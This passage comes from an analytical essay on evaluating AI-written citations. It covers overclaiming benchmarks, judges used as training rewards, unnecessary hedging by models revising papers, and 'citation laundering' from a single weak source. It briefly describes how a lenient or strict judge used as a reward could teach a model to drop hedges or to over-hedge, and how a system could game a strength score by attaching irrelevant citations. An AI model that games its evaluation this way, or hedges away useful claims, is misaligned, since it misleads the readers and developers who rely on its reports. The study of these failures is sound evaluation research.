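Support differs from truth even when judging it takes background knowledge. Zaenen and colleagues, who pressed the organisers about world knowledge, kept the two apart. They point out that a reader can't learn from the sentence "The earth is flat" that it is false. Their account of inference concerns what the author has committed to, and they assume a trustworthy author so that they can study this separately. In the film example, if the page gave the wrong running time for one film, it would still support a claim that gave the resulting total, although the claim would be false. A judge would still need to know which films make up the trilogy, but that knowledge wouldn't reveal the mistake.

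The objection does limit how exactly anyone can label support. Two careful annotators can disagree about the trilogy or the Wal-Mart lawsuit because they make different assumptions about what the reader knows, and more training won't resolve this unless the guidelines specify which assumptions to make. Pair tests avoid some of these disagreements because both claims in a pair usually need the same background. For example, whether a judge may look up "status epilepticus" matters equally for the claim about children and the claim about patients. Annotators can still disagree about the words that differ between the claims, such as whether "emissions" is meaningfully broader than the source's phrase.

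This limits what small differences in scores can show. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators disagreed about support roughly one time in ten. If one judge matches a benchmark's labels on 91% of claims and another on 94%, the second may be more accurate, or its answers may only reflect more of the annotators' assumptions about what a passage doesn't need to state.

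## What a test of one fixed citation leaves out

A judge that passes every pair in ForceBench can recognise a small, clear overstatement when the limit is easy to see in the cited passage. In real answers, most claims probably aren't overstated, and those that are usually differ from the source in more than one feature. ForceBench's pairs also don't cover claims that are too weak, or claims that rest on several pages that all copied the same guess.

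### From constructed pairs to real text

Wang and colleagues chose passages with visible limits, so their test can't measure how common overclaiming is. That requires claims that people or systems wrote for their own purposes. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 such claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. The evidence for each claim is the rest of the same paper, including its tables and figures. Eight language models selected the relevant evidence and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each peer review. In the test set, a claim's label is the average of these scores.

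A graded score suits natural text, where a claim can be slightly too broad and slightly too certain at once. Its weakness here is that models produced the labels. Two people with PhD-level training checked only 30 of the labels, and they agreed with the models at an alpha of 0.62. Reading the reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, so the labels mostly reflect how the eight models read the papers.

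James and colleagues then tested how closely other models matched these labels. Their main measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one judge is consistently harsher, even if both rank the claims in the same order. The best models without special training reached 0.49. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on text alone, and to 0.58 when training also included images of tables and figures. Some overstatement is therefore easier to detect with the figures, which a text-only benchmark leaves out.

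They also ran a small version of a pair test. They kept the evidence from one paper fixed and rewrote a claim about how training moves a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Their trained judge gave 0.85 to a version claiming to "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin, and 0.1 to one saying that "observations suggest" movement towards the origin is one of several dynamics. The scores are in the right order, but the two versions differ in strength much more than "may" and "will" do, and they also differ in content.

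Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *SCIENTIST CREW*, compared planted and real overclaims more directly, though on a tiny scale. Their system uses 30 AI agents to write a research paper, one of which audits the paper's claims. In one finished paper, Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, for example by changing "on digits" (one dataset) to "on both datasets". They also changed five citations to papers that don't support the sentences citing them. The claim auditor and a separate citation auditor flagged all eleven errors in each of three runs.

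Two people then checked five finished papers, two by this system and three by a single AI agent. They found five overreaching sentences and accepted 173. One of the five was about "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. The table compares the claim auditor's results on the planted errors and on these papers. The last row is derived from the other two.

| | Planted overclaims (three runs) | Real overclaims |
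|---|---|---|
| Overclaims flagged | 18 of 18 | 3 of 5 |
| Sound claims flagged | 2 of 57 | 24 of 173 |
| Flags that were right | 18 of 20 | 3 of 27 |

The first row is weak evidence that real overclaims are harder to catch. It includes only five, and one of the two the auditor missed was apparently a p-value that the results don't reproduce, which a claim auditor isn't designed to check.

The drop in the last row is more important. On the real papers, eight out of nine flags were on sentences that people had accepted. Some of those sentences may be overclaims that people missed, since most of the papers had only one human rater. The planted test also made false alarms unlikely, because an earlier run had already accepted its sound claims. But much of the drop comes from overclaims being rarer in the real papers, where they made up under 3% of the claims, compared with 24% in the planted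 test.

A judge that did well on ForceBench, where half of the claims are overstated, would be wrong more often when it flagged claims in a report where few are. If it flags 90% of overstated claims and 10% of sound ones, 90% of its flags would be right on ForceBench, but only about 22% would be right in a report where 3% of the claims are overstated.

Nguyen and Bagci also found why their auditor had passed the sentence about linear classifiers while the paper was being written. The auditor was comparing each sentence with a list of claims that the data supported, and once it had matched this one to a claim about logistic regression, it accepted the broader wording. It flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the list. Nguyen and Bagci then had the auditor list what each study had not tested, and it caught four of the five real overclaims with slightly fewer false alarms.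 They devised this step after seeing the errors, so the gain may not carry over to new papers.

### What a biased judge teaches

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges as possible training rewards, and the judges' error rates show how much they differed in strictness. Half of the 1,248 decisions were about whether a cited page was relevant, and half were about whether it supported the claim. The team had planted errors in about 60% of the claims in one long report, and the cited pages supported only about 115 of all 624 claims (18.4%).

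The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations, such as a mix of true and false details, and nearly all of the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the claims that the pages supported, depending on the judge. The table shows the judges at the two ends of this range, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

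| Judge | F1 on support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18.3% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47.0% | 2% |

The F1 scores barely reflect this difference in strictness. Suppose that a model in training earns 1 for each claim the judge accepts and 0 for each claim it rejects. On average, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one then earns:

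gain = (share of supported claims accepted) − (share of unsupported claims accepted)

This comes to 0.68 with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 0.51 with GPT-OSS-120B. Both are positive, so either judge would on average push the model towards better citations. GPT-OSS-120B is stricter and almost never passes a bad citation, but it gives the weaker signal.

What the model learns also depends on *which* claims the judge gets wrong. Random mistakes by a strict judge would make training noisier but wouldn't favour any particular style. But Leung and colleagues suggest that strict judges may teach models to hedge too much or cite too little, though they didn't train a model to test this. A lenient judge that misses the change from "may" to "will" gives the model no reason to keep "may", and the model will probably drop it if another part of the training rewards confident answers.

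A reward can also be lenient by design. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training research agents in which the citation reward is 60% citation quality and 40% format. Its judge prompt defines "fully supported" to mean that the source supports *most* of the information in a statement. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly could therefore give full marks to "the treatment will help people with migraine" when the cited text is "the treatment may help people with migraine".

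### Hedging everything

A system that hedges every claim will almost never overclaim. If a passage reports that a treatment halved the number of migraine days, it also supports the claim that the treatment may have some effect. That claim passes a support test even though it leaves out nearly everything useful. ForceBench can't detect this failure either, because it includes no claims that are weaker than their evidence supports.

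In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in models that revise research papers. They asked twelve models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. Another model counted *ungrounded qualifications*, which are limits or doubts with no basis in the original paragraph. For each original claim, it also recorded whether the rewrite made the claim weaker or narrower ("softened") or denied it ("retracted"). The qualification rates in the table are for paragraphs that analyse results, and the other columns cover all the paragraphs.

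| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The number of qualifications the models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When asked only to polish, they added no more than the authors had. They added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6-astra still added about 80% as many as it did with the original request. A developer who adds an instruction like this to prevent overclaiming could therefore also get needless hedging.

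Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students compared 58 claims, most of which GPT-6-astra appeared to have retracted in its rewrites, with the full papers. Both students judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They approved all 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper. GPT-6-astra had seen only one paragraph, so a judge with the same paragraph would have found no basis for many of these changes. In one case, it withdrew the authors' explanation of a result, and the full paper showed that they had never separated the effect of input length from other features of the datasets. The verdict on a claim can therefore depend on how much of the source the evaluator includes in the fixed passage.

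The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked from three models, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers still rewarded qualifications. Liao and colleagues had a model delete only the qualifications from 144 rewrites, and two AI reviewers then lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. The cuts may have removed useful content too, since scores fell further when more words were missing. Four human readers found paragraphs that addressed a reviewer's concerns harder to read than polished ones. They rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the former and 4.4 in the latter, but answered every comprehension question correctly for both. This reader study is small, and the versions differed in more than their qualifications. Still, a developer who trained a model using such AI reviewers as a reward would probably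 get more hedging.

A pair test could cover this failure if each item had a third claim, weaker than the licensed one. For a passage reading "the treatment may help people with migraine", the three claims could be that the treatment "may have some effect", "may help people with migraine" and "will help people with migraine". The judge would have to pick the strongest claim the passage supports, so a judge that always picks the most cautious claim would fail. ForceBench already has the other two kinds of claim, so annotators would only need to add the weaker one.

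### Many pages, one origin

A claim can match its cited page and still have almost no evidence behind it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gives the invented example of a place called Veramoor. Every page a model retrieves gives 1204 as its founding date, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Any of the other pages would support the claim that Veramoor dates from 1204, and a judge that saw them all might even accept that the date is "widely documented".

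Jiao and colleagues call this *source-dependence citation laundering*, to distinguish it from the overstatement that ForceBench tests.

Bayes' theorem shows why copies shouldn't count as extra evidence. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the date is right, and each independent record multiplies those odds by 4. A page that copies another would give the same date whether or not that date was right, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

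five independent records: 1 × 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1

one record and four copies: 1 × 4 × 1⁴ = 4 to 1

If the one record is an admitted guess, it should raise the odds by much less than 4.

The benchmark has 100 scenarios of this kind, each with five pages that depend on one weak source, such as a forum guess or a piece of satire. Every scenario is about invented things, so that models can't answer from prior knowledge. As a check, 19 models guessed the answers without seeing the pages, and only 11 of 1,900 guesses matched, mostly by coincidence.

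Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim. A model that doubted everything would do well on the weak origins but fail the controls. The table shows how often seven of the twelve tested models presented the claim as established.

| Model | One weak origin | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
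| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

Seven models presented the weakly sourced claim as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios, and five did so in 0% to 5%. Those five accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so general caution doesn't explain their results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the most controls, partly because it distrusted the placeholder web addresses. The seven weaker models are mostly older or smaller, but developers still use inexpensive models for parts of research systems.

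A model can have a low rate without tracing the citations, because it may only have noticed that the forum post admits to guessing. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 more scenarios in which every page has the same neutral tone. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in two citation links, so that the pages depend on one origin in the first version and on two in the second. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established 4 times with one origin and 93 times with two. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 0 and 50 times, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 53 and 62 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 68 and 75 times. Sonnet and Haiku had evidently been responding mainly to how the weak origin was worded. They would be less reliable on the open web, where a bad source may be worded as confidently as a good one.

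Models also failed to use their own assessments of sources. When asked to label the sources, GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it summarised the pages and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its label to the summary reduced this to 3. Deep research systems that pass summaries between models could lose a warning in the same way. A citation check on the finished report wouldn't detect the loss if the cited page contains the claim.

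The scenarios are artificial, so the study can't measure how often real answers contain this error. Each page also shows which others it cites, whereas on the open web a system would first have to work out which pages copied from which. Still, the study shows that checking whether each page supports the claim would miss the error.

### Reporting the scores separately

An evaluator could report truth, source quality, support and strength as four separate scores. Support, as usually defined, already includes strength, so the evaluator would have to ask separately whether the passage supports some version of the claim about the same subject and event, and whether the claim's wording is too strong, too weak or about right. The first example in the table is one of the well-cited myths from DREAM's corruption study.

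| Claim and citation | Truth | Source quality | Some version supported | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers must change engine oil every 3,000 miles, cited to a page that gives this advice | False | Out of date | Yes | Right |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia, cited to a page with only its population | True | Good | No | Not applicable |
| Valproate "results in" disorders, cited to a passage with "associated with" | True | Good | Yes | Too strong |
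| A treatment "may have some effect", cited to a trial in which it halved migraine days | True | Good | Yes | Too weak |
| Veramoor dates from 1204, cited to a page that repeats a forum guess | Unknown | Poor | Yes | Right |

Each of these claims needs a different repair, and an average score would not show which one is needed. Suppose one system scores 95 for truth, 90 for source quality, 60 for support and 95 for strength, while another scores 70, 80, 95 and 95. Both average 85, but the first needs citations that better support its claims, and the second needs to stop repeating false claims.

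The scores also cover different sets of claims. Strength doesn't apply when the cited passage is about something else, and some claims can't be verified. Each score should come with the number of claims it covers. Otherwise, a system could get a high score for strength by attaching irrelevant citations to its riskiest claims, which would exclude those claims from the score.

The evaluator can check some properties more often than others. Checking support and strength requires only the cited passage, so a judge can do it for every claim. Checking truth takes far more work, so the evaluator may have to check only a random sample. If 80 of 100 sampled claims are true, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to rank two similar systems. For source quality, the evaluator could count independent origins instead of pages.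 Jiao and colleagues added this count to the record that their method passes between models.

Separate scores are useful only if the judge assesses truth and support separately. One way to test this is to cross truth with support, as in the four cells for the capital of Australia. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) uses a similar design, crossing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts, but it varies whether the cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. The citations give only an author, a venue and a year, with no passage to read. Half of them come from a different field than the claim, and for general knowledge claims, even the real citations are to publications on other subjects.

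A test of one fixed citation is still useful for measuring how the mere presence of a citation affects a model. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the rate of wrong answers by 3 to 22 percentage points in the seven models that Khurana and colleagues tested. Those models were responding to claims, not judging citations, but a judge might be affected too. Hiding the author and journal from the judge when it scores support would be a simple precaution.

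To cross truth with support, a benchmark would need actual passages and four versions of each item: a true and a false claim, each with a passage that supports it and one that doesn't. The evaluator could then calculate how much truth affects the support score:

truth effect = average support score for true claims − average support score for false claims

Each average would cover equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so a judge that used only the passages should have a truth effect close to zero. A clearly positive truth effect would mean the support score was partly measuring truth.
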